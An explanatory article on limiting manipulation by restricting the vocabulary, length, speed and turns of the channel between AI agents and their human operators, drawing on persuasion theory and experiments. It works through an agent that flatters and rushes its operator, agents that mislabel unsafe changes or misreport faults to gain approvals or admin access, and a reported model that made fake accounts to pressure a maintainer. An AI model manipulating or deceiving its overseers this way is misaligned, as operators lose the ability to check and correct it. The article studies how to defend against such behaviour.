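# Restricting the vocabulary between human operators and AI systems to limit manipulation

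## What it means to restrict an operator channel

An operator channel is the means by which an AI system and its operator exchange messages. The operator is the person who instructs, supervises or approves the system's work, such as a programmer who reviews a coding agent's code or an engineer who decides whether an automated change goes live. Most operator channels carry free text, the unrestricted language of an ordinary chat. A restricted channel limits the words, sentence forms, message length, speed or number of turns.

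An AI system needs free text to report what it has done and why, but it can also use that text to mislead, flatter or rush its operator. Limiting the system to fixed reports and answers would give it fewer ways to manipulate the operator, but the operator would also learn less. Pilots and air traffic controllers have long accepted a similar tradeoff by using standard radio phrases, known as phraseology, though mainly to prevent misunderstanding.

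### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

Persuasion is communication meant to change what someone believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decisions. Deception, which instills false beliefs, is a form of manipulation. Someone may also manipulate a colleague without saying anything false, for example by playing on their guilt.

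Social engineering means getting people to grant access or take actions by deceiving or pressuring them. A familiar example is a criminal writing to an accountant in the boss's name to ask for an urgent transfer. An AI agent that talked its operator into widening its permissions would be doing the same thing from inside the company.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus definition of manipulation, only four elements that the various definitions draw on: an incentive to influence people, intent, covertness and harm. Covertness is one way to tell manipulation from persuasion, since people generally know when someone is openly trying to persuade them. The two mix in real conversations, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body.

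Restricted channels are appealing partly because the definition of manipulation is unclear. A monitor that screens free text for manipulation needs some definition of it, a difficulty that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research survey with more than 100 expert contributors. A restricted channel needs no such definition because it checks only whether a message belongs to the permitted set. But because this rule ignores content, it blocks sound reasons as well as manipulation.

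### Why the persuasion of supervisors is a concern

Bengio and colleagues conclude that, in experiments, AI systems are often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's minds. In one study in their survey, people shifted their beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking with an AI system, and by 9 points after talking with another person. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) that, in more recent work, AI outperformed human experts at persuasion in short text conversations. Bengio and colleagues list persuasion, along with deception and evading oversight, among the capabilities that could help an AI system escape human control.

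An AI system can learn to manipulate people without being designed to. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation, and developers then train them on human approval, which a model can win by being convincing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which such feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without improving the answers. AISI (2026) found that, in a July 2026 security test, a model created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

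The evidence closest to an operator's daily work concerns honest persuasion by an AI agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. Fifty practitioners of causal inference (working out causes from data) analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and delivered a policy recommendation. At four analytical decisions and at the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case it could for that option, and participants did not know that its side had been chosen this way.

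On the four analytical decisions, participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The coin flips on those decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61%. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's talking points, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

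The trial does not establish whether the agent's arguments persuaded these analysts or whether the analysts would have accepted any suggestion from a competent agent. If the arguments persuaded them, a channel without arguments would remove most of the effect. Otherwise, a bare "option A" would have worked as well.

Laboratory results may not fully carry over to practice. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective in the real world, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, holds that real influence may be harder to achieve than experiments suggest. Bengio and colleagues name several obstacles, including the cost of getting content in front of people and the competing views those people hear. These two give operators little protection, because operators read the agent's messages as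 part of their job and may hear from no one else on a technical question. A third obstacle does apply to them: being wrong has worse consequences in real life than in a laboratory, so people have more reason to be careful.

### Five things a channel can limit

Proposals to limit an AI's answers predate today's chatbots. In *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (WBEs are whole brain emulations, or simulated human brains), Armstrong (2015) sketched an AI adviser whose answers would be short, use a specialised vocabulary or come from a predetermined list. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turned this into a design for a question-answering AI that can choose only from a list of permitted answers, in the extreme case yes or no. They restricted the answers because an AI that could answer freely might manipulate its users into giving it more control.

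Those proposals combine several limits that a designer can set separately. A limit on vocabulary fixes which words or codes may appear, and a limit on grammar fixes how they may combine. A channel with a few hundred permitted words and free grammar would still allow "you lose customers now". A rule that every sentence must name a component and its state would block that sentence, even if the channel allowed every word in the dictionary. A controlled language is a subset of a natural language with a fixed vocabulary and fixed grammar rules. A message set goes further and lists every message the channel allows.

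Message length is a third limit. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the size of the shortest harmful message and permitting only shorter ones. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and five bits allow a choice among 32 answers. Nobody has measured how short a message can be and still harm a human reader, and they concede that an unsure designer may have to permit far fewer messages than would be ideal.

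A speed limit restricts how much text a communicator can deliver in a given time. A slow channel gives the operator time to check one claim before the next arrives, and a compulsory pause between a proposal and its approval weakens any demand for an instant decision. Neither measure changes the content of the messages.

The number of turns matters because persuasion can build up. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that a back-and-forth exchange lets an AI system adjust its approach to what the user has just typed, and that a long exchange lets it proceed in steps too small to notice. Carroll and colleagues argue similarly that a recommender system, which chooses what people see online, cannot addict anyone in a single step but might do so over many.

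Multiple turns can also defeat a limit on message length. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a question with 1,024 possible answers and a designer who trusts no message longer than five bits. Two AI systems could each supply five bits, since 32 × 32 = 1,024, but some pairs of answers on the list may be unsafe together even if every answer is safe alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise asking questions that break into small parts, so that the operator can verify each part before asking for the next.

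Carroll and colleagues argue that a system whose outputs barely affect people will probably have no incentive to learn how to change them. By that reasoning, a restricted channel would do the most good if developers also used it during training. If they added it only afterwards, to a system that had already learned persuasion in free text, it would block the skill without removing it.

### Two directions

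Limits on the AI's output directly restrict its ability to persuade, because they take away argument, tone, framing and well-chosen examples. Limits on the operator's input address other problems.

The most obvious problem with free typing is ambiguity. If an operator types "clean up the old ones", the agent has to guess which files they mean, which a command with a named target would avoid. Free typing also reveals personal information. Operators mention that they are tired, that a manager is annoyed, or that they have never understood this part of the system, and a persuader could use all of it. How much this would help the persuader is uncertain. Some of the studies that Bengio and colleagues reviewed found that personalised messages persuade about 3 percentage points better, while others found a small effect or none.

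Free text also lets operators grant authority by accident. A tired operator might write "Do whatever you need to get this working tonight," and an agent may take it as permission for things that the company never meant to allow. Bengio and colleagues count permissions, such as the authority to execute code or start a payment, among the features of a deployment that matter most for the risk of losing control. If the operator can only approve a numbered proposal, nobody can widen those permissions with a careless instruction.

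A company could restrict only one direction of the channel. If operators were limited to fixed commands while the agent wrote free text, grants of authority would stay orderly, but the agent could persuade operators as before. Operators would also be unable to ask questions they need for supervision, such as "what happens if we wait until Monday?" Restricting the agent instead would still let operators reveal personal details, but the agent would have little room to exploit them.

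### One proposal, written twice

Suppose that an AI agent looks after the live software of a company that sells goods online. The agent may propose changes, and an operator approves or holds each one. In free text, a proposal might read like this:

> I've found the cause of the failed payments. The checkout service drops its database connections after 30 seconds, which is too short at busy times. I'd like to raise the limit to 120 seconds on the live servers. In the test environment this cut failures from 2.1% to 0.3%. The reporting service shares those connections, and I couldn't test how it behaves at month end, which is tomorrow. You've approved changes like this before and your judgement has always been spot on. We're losing about 40 orders an hour, and the Dublin team has already signed off, so it would be a pity if we were the ones holding this up. Could you approve it in the next ten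 minutes?

Now suppose that the company replaces free text with a set of ten messages.

| Sender | Message | Fields | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | PROPOSE | action, target, risk level, evidence reference | asks to make a change |
| Agent | CONFIRM | operator's last message | repeats an instruction so that the operator can check it (a readback) |
| Agent | DONE | proposal number, evidence reference | the change is live |
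| Agent | FAILED | proposal number, evidence reference | the change did not work |
| Agent | NO FIT | proposal number, if any | no message in the set suits the situation |
| Operator | APPROVE | proposal number | make the change |
| Operator | HOLD | proposal number | do not make the change |
| Operator | EVIDENCE | proposal number | send a further evidence reference |
| Operator | ROLL BACK | proposal number | undo the change |
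| Operator | STOP | none | cease all work |

Each field has a type, so the agent cannot slip a sentence into it. The action comes from a list of 12, the target from the company's inventory of 400 components and settings, and the risk level is low, medium or high. The evidence reference is the number of a record that the company's own test system produced. NO FIT opens the plain-language fallback, a permitted way to leave the fixed vocabulary, but only if the operator agrees. The channel numbers the proposals itself, and this one becomes:

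> PROPOSE 4412. Action: RAISE LIMIT. Target: CHECKOUT DATABASE TIMEOUT. Risk: MEDIUM. Evidence: TEST 8841.

The restricted message omits the compliment, the ten-minute deadline, the reminder of past approvals, the Dublin team and the hint that the operator is causing the delay. It also omits the diagnosis, and the operator has to open records to find the new value of 120 seconds and the drop in failures. The worst loss is the warning about the reporting service, which has been reduced to the word MEDIUM. It was the one fact in the original that might have led a careful operator to wait two days. The 40 lost orders an hour are harder to classify, because they put pressure on the operator but, if the figure is true, are also a good reason to decide quickly.

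The agent still has some influence through its choice of what to propose, when to send it, which test to cite and which risk level to enter. A false LOW deceives as effectively as a false paragraph would, though it may be easier to catch because a colleague or a program can compare a typed field with the record. The channel is also wider than "ten messages" suggests. The first three fields of PROPOSE allow 12 × 400 × 3 = 14,400 combinations, or nearly 14 bits, before the agent picks a test record.

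Evaluating such a channel requires evidence of how much manipulation it removes and how much oversight it weakens. Both can be measured by the share of bad changes that operators approve. Let *M* be the fall in that share when the agent is trying to mislead, and *C* the rise when the agent is honest but can no longer pass on its warnings. If a fraction *p* of the bad changes comes from a misleading agent, and all bad changes do equal damage, the restriction reduces total damage when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*C*. With *p* at 1%, a channel that cut successful deception by 50 percentage points would have no net benefit if operators missed about half a percentage point more of the honest errors. The case for restriction is stronger if a deliberately misleading proposal does far more damage than an honest mistake, which is what advocates of restriction fear.

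## Theory: what a persuader can do with few messages

Economists have studied how far a self-interested adviser can steer a decision-maker with a given number of messages. This is closely related to *M*, the successful deception that a restricted channel removes. Their models usually assume that the decision-maker reasons flawlessly and is immune to flattery and pressure. Real operators make mistakes and can be swayed by both, but the assumption lets economists calculate how much persuasion remains without rhetoric.

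### Bayesian persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the standard model, in which a sender provides information and a receiver acts on it. The receiver's decision depends on the state of the world, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Both parties start with the same prior, the probability they give to each state before any message arrives. Before learning the state, the sender chooses a rule that sets how often each message will follow each state. The sender cannot depart from this rule later, a condition economists call commitment. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message, uses Bayes' rule to calculate an updated probability (the posterior), and then takes whatever action is best for the receiver.

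In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A fully revealing investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. This incriminates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge convicts them all despite knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

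The prosecutor cannot make the judge more suspicious of every defendant, because the judge's posteriors, weighted by how often each one occurs, must average to the prior. Here the judge is 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the other 40%, which averages to the prior of 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only restriction Bayes' rule imposes, so a sender can produce any mixture of posteriors with the right average. The best mixture usually moves as many cases as possible just over the receiver's threshold and lets the rest fall far below it.

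### Two words are enough for a yes-or-no decision

Suppose 60% of the changes an AI agent proposes are safe, and the operator approves a change only when at least 90% confident that it is safe. This threshold means that one unsafe approval does as much harm as nine safe ones do good. Without information from the agent, the operator approves nothing. An honest agent that reports SAFE or UNSAFE gets 60% of its proposals approved.

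An agent that seeks only approval can win more of it by reporting SAFE for every safe change and for one unsafe change in six. Out of 300 proposals, 180 are safe and 120 are unsafe, so the agent reports SAFE 200 times, 20 of them for unsafe changes. Each time, the operator is correct to be 90% confident that the change is safe, and approves it. The agent wins approval for 66.7% of its proposals, and one in ten approved changes is unsafe. No rule does better, because at least nine-tenths of approved changes must be safe and only 60% of all changes are, which limits approvals to 0.6 / 0.9 = 66.7% of proposals.

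The persuader's approval rate is only 6.7 percentage points higher than an honest agent's would be, but the difference eliminates the operator's benefit. If a safe approval counts as +1 and an unsafe one as −9, honest reports give the operator 180 points over 300 proposals. The persuader's reports give 180 − (9 × 20) = 0, the same as having no agent and approving nothing.

A richer language would not help this agent. If it wrote a different essay for every proposal, and some essays led to approval, it could replace all of those essays with the single word SAFE. The operator's confidence after SAFE would be an average of the confidence levels those essays produced, each at least 90%, so it would also be at least 90%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that a sender loses nothing by sending only recommended actions. A persuader therefore never needs more messages than the receiver has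 actions. Aybas and Turkel (2026) note in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* that it never needs more messages than there are states either. A limit on the number of messages therefore has no effect unless it is below both the number of actions and the number of states.

For an approve-or-hold decision, that smaller number is two. If the operator is an ideal reasoner, replacing free text with SAFE and UNSAFE removes no manipulation, so *M* in the break-even formula is zero. With only one possible message, the operator would learn nothing from the channel.

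### Five faults and too few words

A limit on messages can constrain the persuader when the operator has more actions to choose from. Aybas and Turkel analyse "belief-threshold games", in which the receiver has a safe default and several risky actions. Each risky action is right in one state, and the receiver takes it only if the probability of that state reaches a threshold. The sender gains equally from every risky action and nothing from the default.

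Suppose one of five faults, A to E, has caused a service to fail, with prior probabilities of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%. Each fault needs a different repair. The operator authorises a repair only when at least 80% confident in the matching fault, and otherwise waits. The AI agent gets credit for any repair, right or wrong.

With two messages, the agent's best rule is to report A whenever the fault is A and in about 11% of cases where it isn't. A report of A is correct 80% of the time, and the operator authorises a repair in 37.5% of all cases. In all other cases the agent sends the second message, and the operator doesn't authorise a repair.

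Aybas and Turkel describe the general solution as a probability budget. At least 80% of the cases behind any message that triggers a repair must have the fault it names, and the priors limit how many such cases exist. Let *T* be the threshold and *S*(*k*) the sum of the *k* largest priors. If *S*(*k*) is at least *T*, all *k* messages can trigger repairs and the agent always gets one. Otherwise, at least one message must lead to the default, and the agent succeeds in *S*(*k* − 1)/*T* of cases. That is 30/80, or 37.5%, with two messages and 55/80, or 68.75%, with three. With four, the largest priors add up to 90%, which exceeds the threshold, so the agent can get a repair every time by spreading the cases of fault E over the other four names, and every report is still 90% reliable.

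An honest agent with the same number of messages would name the commonest faults one by one and report OTHER for the rest.

| Messages | Persuader obtains a repair | Persuader obtains a wrong repair | Honest agent obtains the right repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5% | 7.5% | 30% |
| 3 | 68.75% | 13.75% | 55% |
| 4 | 100% | 10–20% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 0–20% | 100% |

The ranges arise because a persuader with four or five messages can choose among several rules that always win a repair, and some of these rules cause more errors than others. Cutting the vocabulary from four messages to two reduces manipulation and help almost equally, lowering the persuader's success by 62.5% and the honest agent's by 60%.

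With five messages, this persuader gains nothing from deception, because naming the true fault also gets a repair every time. With four, it can get a repair every time only by misreporting fault E, so the smaller vocabulary gives it a reason to mislead. If it does, at least one repair in ten is wrong.

The effect of a message limit depends on whether the agent is indifferent between repairs. Aybas and Turkel also solve the case of a sender who values only some of the risky actions. Suppose the agent wants only the repair for fault E, because that repair comes with administrator access. It can obtain that repair in at most 10/80, or 12.5%, of cases. It needs only two messages to do so, one for E and one for everything else, and more messages would not raise that share. A limit on the number of messages therefore hampers an agent that would accept many outcomes but barely affects one with a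 single fixed aim, and operators have more reason to fear the second kind.

### What one more message is worth

A designer who cannot describe the agent's goals in this much detail can still use a general bound. Aybas and Turkel proved that giving a persuader with *k* messages one more adds at most 2/(*k* − 1) times its current success, measured on a scale where its worst outcome is zero. A third message can at most triple its success, a fourth can at most double it, an eleventh can add at most 22%, and a hundred-and-first about 2%. In the five-fault example, the third message adds 31.25 percentage points, while the bound allows 75.

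The proof starts with the best rule for *k* + 1 messages and merges two of them into one. At worst, the persuader loses everything those two messages contributed. An average pair contributes 2/(*k* + 1) of the total, so for at least one pair the persuader loses no more than that share. Rearranging gives the bound.

Applying the same argument repeatedly shows that a persuader cut from *m* messages to *k* keeps at least *k*(*k* − 1)/(*m*(*m* − 1)) of its success. Halving a ten-message list therefore removes at most 78% of that success, and often removes none because the persuader was not using the extra messages. Removing a few entries from a list of several hundred gives almost no protection.

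How much a limit harms an honest sender also varies widely. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang, 2018) models a mediator who knows what a buyer would pay and sends a signal to a seller, who then sets a price. If the mediator shares the seller's goal of maximizing revenue, then with 1,000 possible valuations and ten signals, the seller may earn only around a hundredth of what full information would bring. If the mediator instead cares about the combined welfare of buyer and seller, the number of signals needed to come close to the maximum grows only with the logarithm of the number of valuations. These are worst-case results, and a mediator who cares about welfare is hardly a manipulator, but they show that a limit can do more harm to a sender who shares the receiver's goal than to one who doesn't.

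Limiting a persuader to fewer messages can also help the person being persuaded. In the 2024 version of their paper, Aybas and Turkel describe an advertiser who knows whether a customer is a poor, weak or strong match for a product and gains equally from a click or a purchase. With three possible adverts, the advertiser uses one to win clicks and another to win purchases, and one in three customers who see either advert is a poor match. With two, it has to win everyone with the same advert, and only 7% of the customers who see that advert are poor matches. The advertiser's success rate falls from 52.5% to about 37%, and with the preferences that Aybas and Turkel assume, the customer's expected payoff rises by more than a quarter. Customers gain only if they benefit enough from the extra certainty. The abstract, introduction and conclusion of the 2026 version leave out the claim that fewer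 messages can help customers.

### An agent that cannot commit

All of these results assume commitment. That assumption has some basis for an AI system, because a deployed model is a fixed program and an operator with thousands of past reports and their outcomes can estimate how often SAFE is wrong. But an error rate estimated from routine changes may not hold for an unusual one, and an agent could behave well until the stakes were high.

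Without commitment, the model becomes cheap talk, which Crawford and Sobel analysed in 1982. The sender loses nothing by sending a message, and the receiver can't verify it. After learning the state, the sender picks whichever message serves it best. If SAFE wins approval, an agent that always wants approval will send SAFE every time. The operator can then conclude from SAFE only that the change is 60% likely to be safe, which isn't enough to approve it, so the agent gets no approvals.

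That protects the operator only if the operator knows what the agent wants. Suppose the operator thinks the agent is probably honest but might be a dishonest one that labels every change SAFE. The operator will keep approving changes labeled SAFE as long as they put the chance of dishonesty at one in six or less. This is the same fraction as before, because the operator's confidence depends only on how often unsafe changes are labeled SAFE. Under that condition, a dishonest agent gets every unsafe change approved using only the word SAFE.

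In the five-fault example, the message limit has an all-or-nothing effect without commitment. Aybas and Turkel's analysis of cheap talk implies that every message the agent uses must serve it equally well, or it would drop the worse ones. With two or three messages, at least one must lead to no repair, so the agent obtains no repairs at all. With four, every message can trigger a repair, and the agent can obtain one every time. Removing the fourth message eliminates this persuader's influence, while an honest agent that the operator trusts would fall only from 75% to 55%. This is the strongest result in this literature in favour of a restricted channel, but if the agent misreports only fault E, nine in ten of the lost repairs would have been right.

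The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has a legal duty to report the full result of the investigation. The evidence field in the online shop's message set partly substitutes for this duty by making the agent's claims checkable, but the agent still chooses which test to cite.

### Many decisions over one channel

An operator usually approves many changes, and a persuader can exploit that. In *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, Le Treust and Tomala (2017) consider a firm that wants investors to fund its projects. Half of the projects are good. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they fund a project only if it is at least 7/8 likely to be good. With one message per project, the firm can get 4/7 (about 57%) of its projects funded.

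Now the investors allow only half as many messages as there are projects. If the firm uses its messages on half of the projects and stays silent about the others, it gets 2/7 of all projects funded. It does better by pairing the projects and sending one message per pair. It always sends GOOD if both projects are good, never if both are bad, and one time in six if only one is good. Investors hear GOOD for a third of the pairs. Each project in those pairs has exactly a 7/8 chance of being good, so investors fund both, and the share of funded projects rises to 1/3. As the firm links more projects together, the share approaches 51.9%, which is less than a tenth below the share it gets with one message per project.

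The limit of 51.9% comes from information theory. The capacity of a channel is the largest number of bits it can carry reliably, and a noiseless channel with *m* messages carries log₂ *m* bits per use. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact with probability *p* also has a size in bits, its entropy:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Le Treust and Tomala proved that messages cannot reduce the receiver's average uncertainty per decision by more than the channel's capacity per decision, and that a sender who can link enough decisions together can get arbitrarily close to the best result this limit allows. The number of messages, the number of turns and the noise on the line affect that result only by changing the capacity per decision. In the long run, limits on length and limits on turns are therefore interchangeable, and tightening one while relaxing the other may leave the sender's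 best result unchanged.

By the same arithmetic, an honest agent can need more capacity than a persuader. In the approval example, the operator's initial uncertainty about each change is *H*(0.6), or 0.97 bits, and an honest agent must remove all of it to report every change correctly. The persuader leaves the operator 90% sure in two-thirds of cases and certain in the rest. The average remaining uncertainty is 2/3 × *H*(0.9), or 0.31 bits, so the persuader has used only 0.66 bits per change. A channel with a capacity between 0.66 and 0.97 bits per change would stop the honest agent from reporting every change correctly but would barely limit the persuader.

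Noise is no more reliable as a defence. In an example from Le Treust and Tomala's draft, a firm seeks funding from an investor over a two-message channel that garbles one message in four. A single message can never make the investor more than 75% confident in a project, which is too little to get it funded. But over many linked projects with one message each, the firm gets about 30% funded, a little over half of what it would get with a perfect channel.

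This kind of linking would be difficult with human operators, because the sender has to know about the whole batch in advance and the receiver has to collect all the messages and work out what they jointly imply before acting. The scheme fails if the operator decides on each proposal before seeing the next. Linking only two proposals is simpler, though, and resembles an ordinary request to approve two changes together. Even if the list of messages is fixed, the sender can convey information beyond their official meanings by choosing which message to send and when.

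### Limiting the operator instead

A company could limit the operator's actions instead of the vocabulary. Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021) examine this idea in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*. Their opening example is a professor who praises two former students equally until a colleague explains that the department can interview only one. The professor then admits that one of them is a bit stronger.

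They proved that with two states and two actions, a more constrained receiver never does worse, provided that the sender is partially aligned. In the approval example, partial alignment means that the agent wants every change approved but would still rather have a safe change approved than an unsafe one. If the operator may approve at most 180 of the 300 proposals, the agent can no longer get 200 approvals, so it drops the 20 unsafe changes and reports SAFE only when that is true. The operator's benefit rises from 0 to 180 points, as high as with an honest agent, although the channel still has two words. A cap of 190 would bring half of that gain.

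The cap must be at least the true share of safe changes, which an operator may not know. The cap also achieves little if the agent prefers to get unsafe changes approved, because the agent would use its 180 approvals on 162 safe changes and 18 unsafe ones, and the operator's benefit would stay at zero. Su and colleagues give an example in which, without partial alignment, the constraint leaves the receiver slightly worse off.

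The result also fails with three states. Su and colleagues give a counterexample in which the states are equally likely and the receiver has one matching action for each. Without a constraint, the sender recommends action 1 in states 1 and 2 and action 3 in state 3, which gives the receiver an average utility of 3. When the receiver may take action 1 only half of the time, the sender combines the leftover cases of state 2 with cases of state 3 and recommends action 2 for both. The receiver then no longer learns about state 3 reliably, and average utility falls to 17/6, or about 2.83. Su and colleagues can restore the result for three states with further assumptions about both parties' preferences, but they consider these too restrictive to be of much practical use. A cap on approvals is therefore promising for approve-or-hold decisions, but its benefit is uncertain for more complex decisions.

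### Operators who are not ideal reasoners

An ideal reasoner who knows the sender's rule can never do worse by listening than by ignoring the messages. If all operators were like this, manipulation would make the agent less useful than it could be, but would leave no one worse off than having no agent, and there would be little reason to restrict free text. The case for restriction must therefore rest mostly on how real operators differ from this ideal.

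In these models, a message matters only for what it reveals about the state. A compliment or a deadline that the agent would attach to any proposal reveals nothing, so an ideal operator disregards it. Real people respond to rhetoric and rapport, and the sheer volume of an AI's claims can also persuade them. A model can represent this by letting pressure lower the operator's threshold. If an insistent message lowers it from 90% to 80%, the agent can win approval for 225 of 300 changes instead of 200. Unsafe approvals rise from 20 to 45, or from 16.7% to 37.5% of all unsafe changes. A channel that removed the pressure would restore the original threshold and prevent 25 unsafe approvals, which makes *M* about 21 percentage points. The size of the drop in the threshold is an illustrative assumption, and only experiments can measure the real one.

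Other operators may believe a SAFE label because they never consider what the agent could gain by lying. A persuader facing such an operator would label all 300 changes SAFE and get all 120 unsafe ones approved. Restricting the vocabulary does not protect this operator, since the agent can deceive with a single word. Outside checks on the agent's reports would help more.

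## Experiments on limiting how much a persuader can say

The closest experimental test of a restricted channel so far capped the length and speed of an AI's messages but left the AI free to choose its words. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran it as part of four experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covered 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. They published their hypotheses and planned analyses for all four experiments in advance.

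### An AI held to human length and speed

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner and then rated their agreement again. Software matched them at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, an AI that talked about something non-political. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person. A typical conversation took six turns and 14 minutes. The persuasive effect is how many points closer to the persuader's side participants ended up than the control group did.

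The human persuaders ranged from ordinary crowd workers to world champion debaters. All except the randomly selected laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters picked the proposals they expected to argue best.

| Persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | none | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | about 10,000 conversations each over their careers; a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
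| Selected laypeople | 87 | top performers among 1,154 entrants to a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | semi-finalists or better at major international competitions; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | returning debaters with 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | instructed to argue with facts and evidence | 12.9 (13.9 in the first two experiments) |

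Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual human who reliably did better than the AI. Among participants who started out opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with people, depending on the group. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It raised their persuasive effect by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

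The gap closed only when the experimenters limited the length and speed of the AI's replies. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. The second experiment included a version of the AI with roughly the debaters' throughput, the amount of text delivered in a given time. Its messages averaged 55 words and arrived after 92 seconds. This version was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unlimited AI and about as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

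The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the experimenters gave each model a new target every day. If *D* is the debaters' average length, *L* the model's average so far and *q* the share of the data already collected, the next target was (*D* − *qL*)/(1 − *q*). With *D* at 51 words, a model that had averaged 61 words by the halfway point would get a target of 41. Adjusting the target works for an experiment, which needs only the right average. An operator channel would have to reject long messages in software, because a request for brevity relies on the cooperation of the AI that the channel is meant to restrain.

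### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage mainly to the number of factual claims it makes. They counted about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation from the unlimited AI and about 12 from the limited one. Conversations with both versions lasted about six and a half turns, so the cap removed more than four-fifths of the AI's text but only two-thirds of its claims. The limited AI made roughly one claim every 30 words, compared with one every 50 for the unlimited AI.

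Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims they made, measured on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. Participants' ratings were consistent with this explanation. Capping how much the AI could say lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation by only six or seven points.

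*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, had already linked persuasion to the number of claims a model makes. The researchers had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and randomly gave each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, was less persuasive than the simple instruction. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

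In these experiments, most of the persuasive effect came from factual content, which operators need for oversight. This is awkward for advocates of restricted channels, who want to remove flattery, pressure and emotional appeals. In the online shop's free-text proposal, for example, the failure rates and lost orders might influence the operator more than the compliment does.

Factual claims are more of a worry because participants mostly couldn't tell true ones from false ones. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Instructions on how to persuade can also make a model less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) told one version of GPT-4o to use information, 62%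 of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model told to fabricate evidence made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. These results favour channels that replace claims with references to records, such as the test numbers in the shop's message set, since operators seem unlikely to spot a false claim by reading it.

The researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, and they cannot tell whether each claim adds a little persuasion, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that convinces a given listener, or whether people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. The number of claims also poorly explains the debaters' results. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. The limited AI made about 12 claims but persuaded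 no better than the coached debaters. Either the debaters had some other advantage, or claims beyond the first few add little.

### How much persuasion survives the cap

The unlimited AI's effect in the first two experiments was 13.9 points. Subtracting the 4.2 points that the cap removed leaves 9.7, or about 70% of the original effect. The confidence interval for the loss is 2.8 to 5.5 points, which corresponds to about 60 to 80% of the effect remaining. A stricter cap would presumably remove more, but the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points with only about three claims per conversation. A channel that allows a few sentences of argument therefore probably leaves most of the persuasion in place.

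Because the cap limited length and speed together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A delay might help by itself, since Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages give readers less chance to think of counterarguments. *Reasoning or Rambling* (2025) varied only length, in debates between AI agents. Longer arguments generally changed more answers, especially on objective questions, though the gains were uneven and very long arguments could be less persuasive. This suggests that length matters on its own, but AI agents may not react to long arguments as people do.

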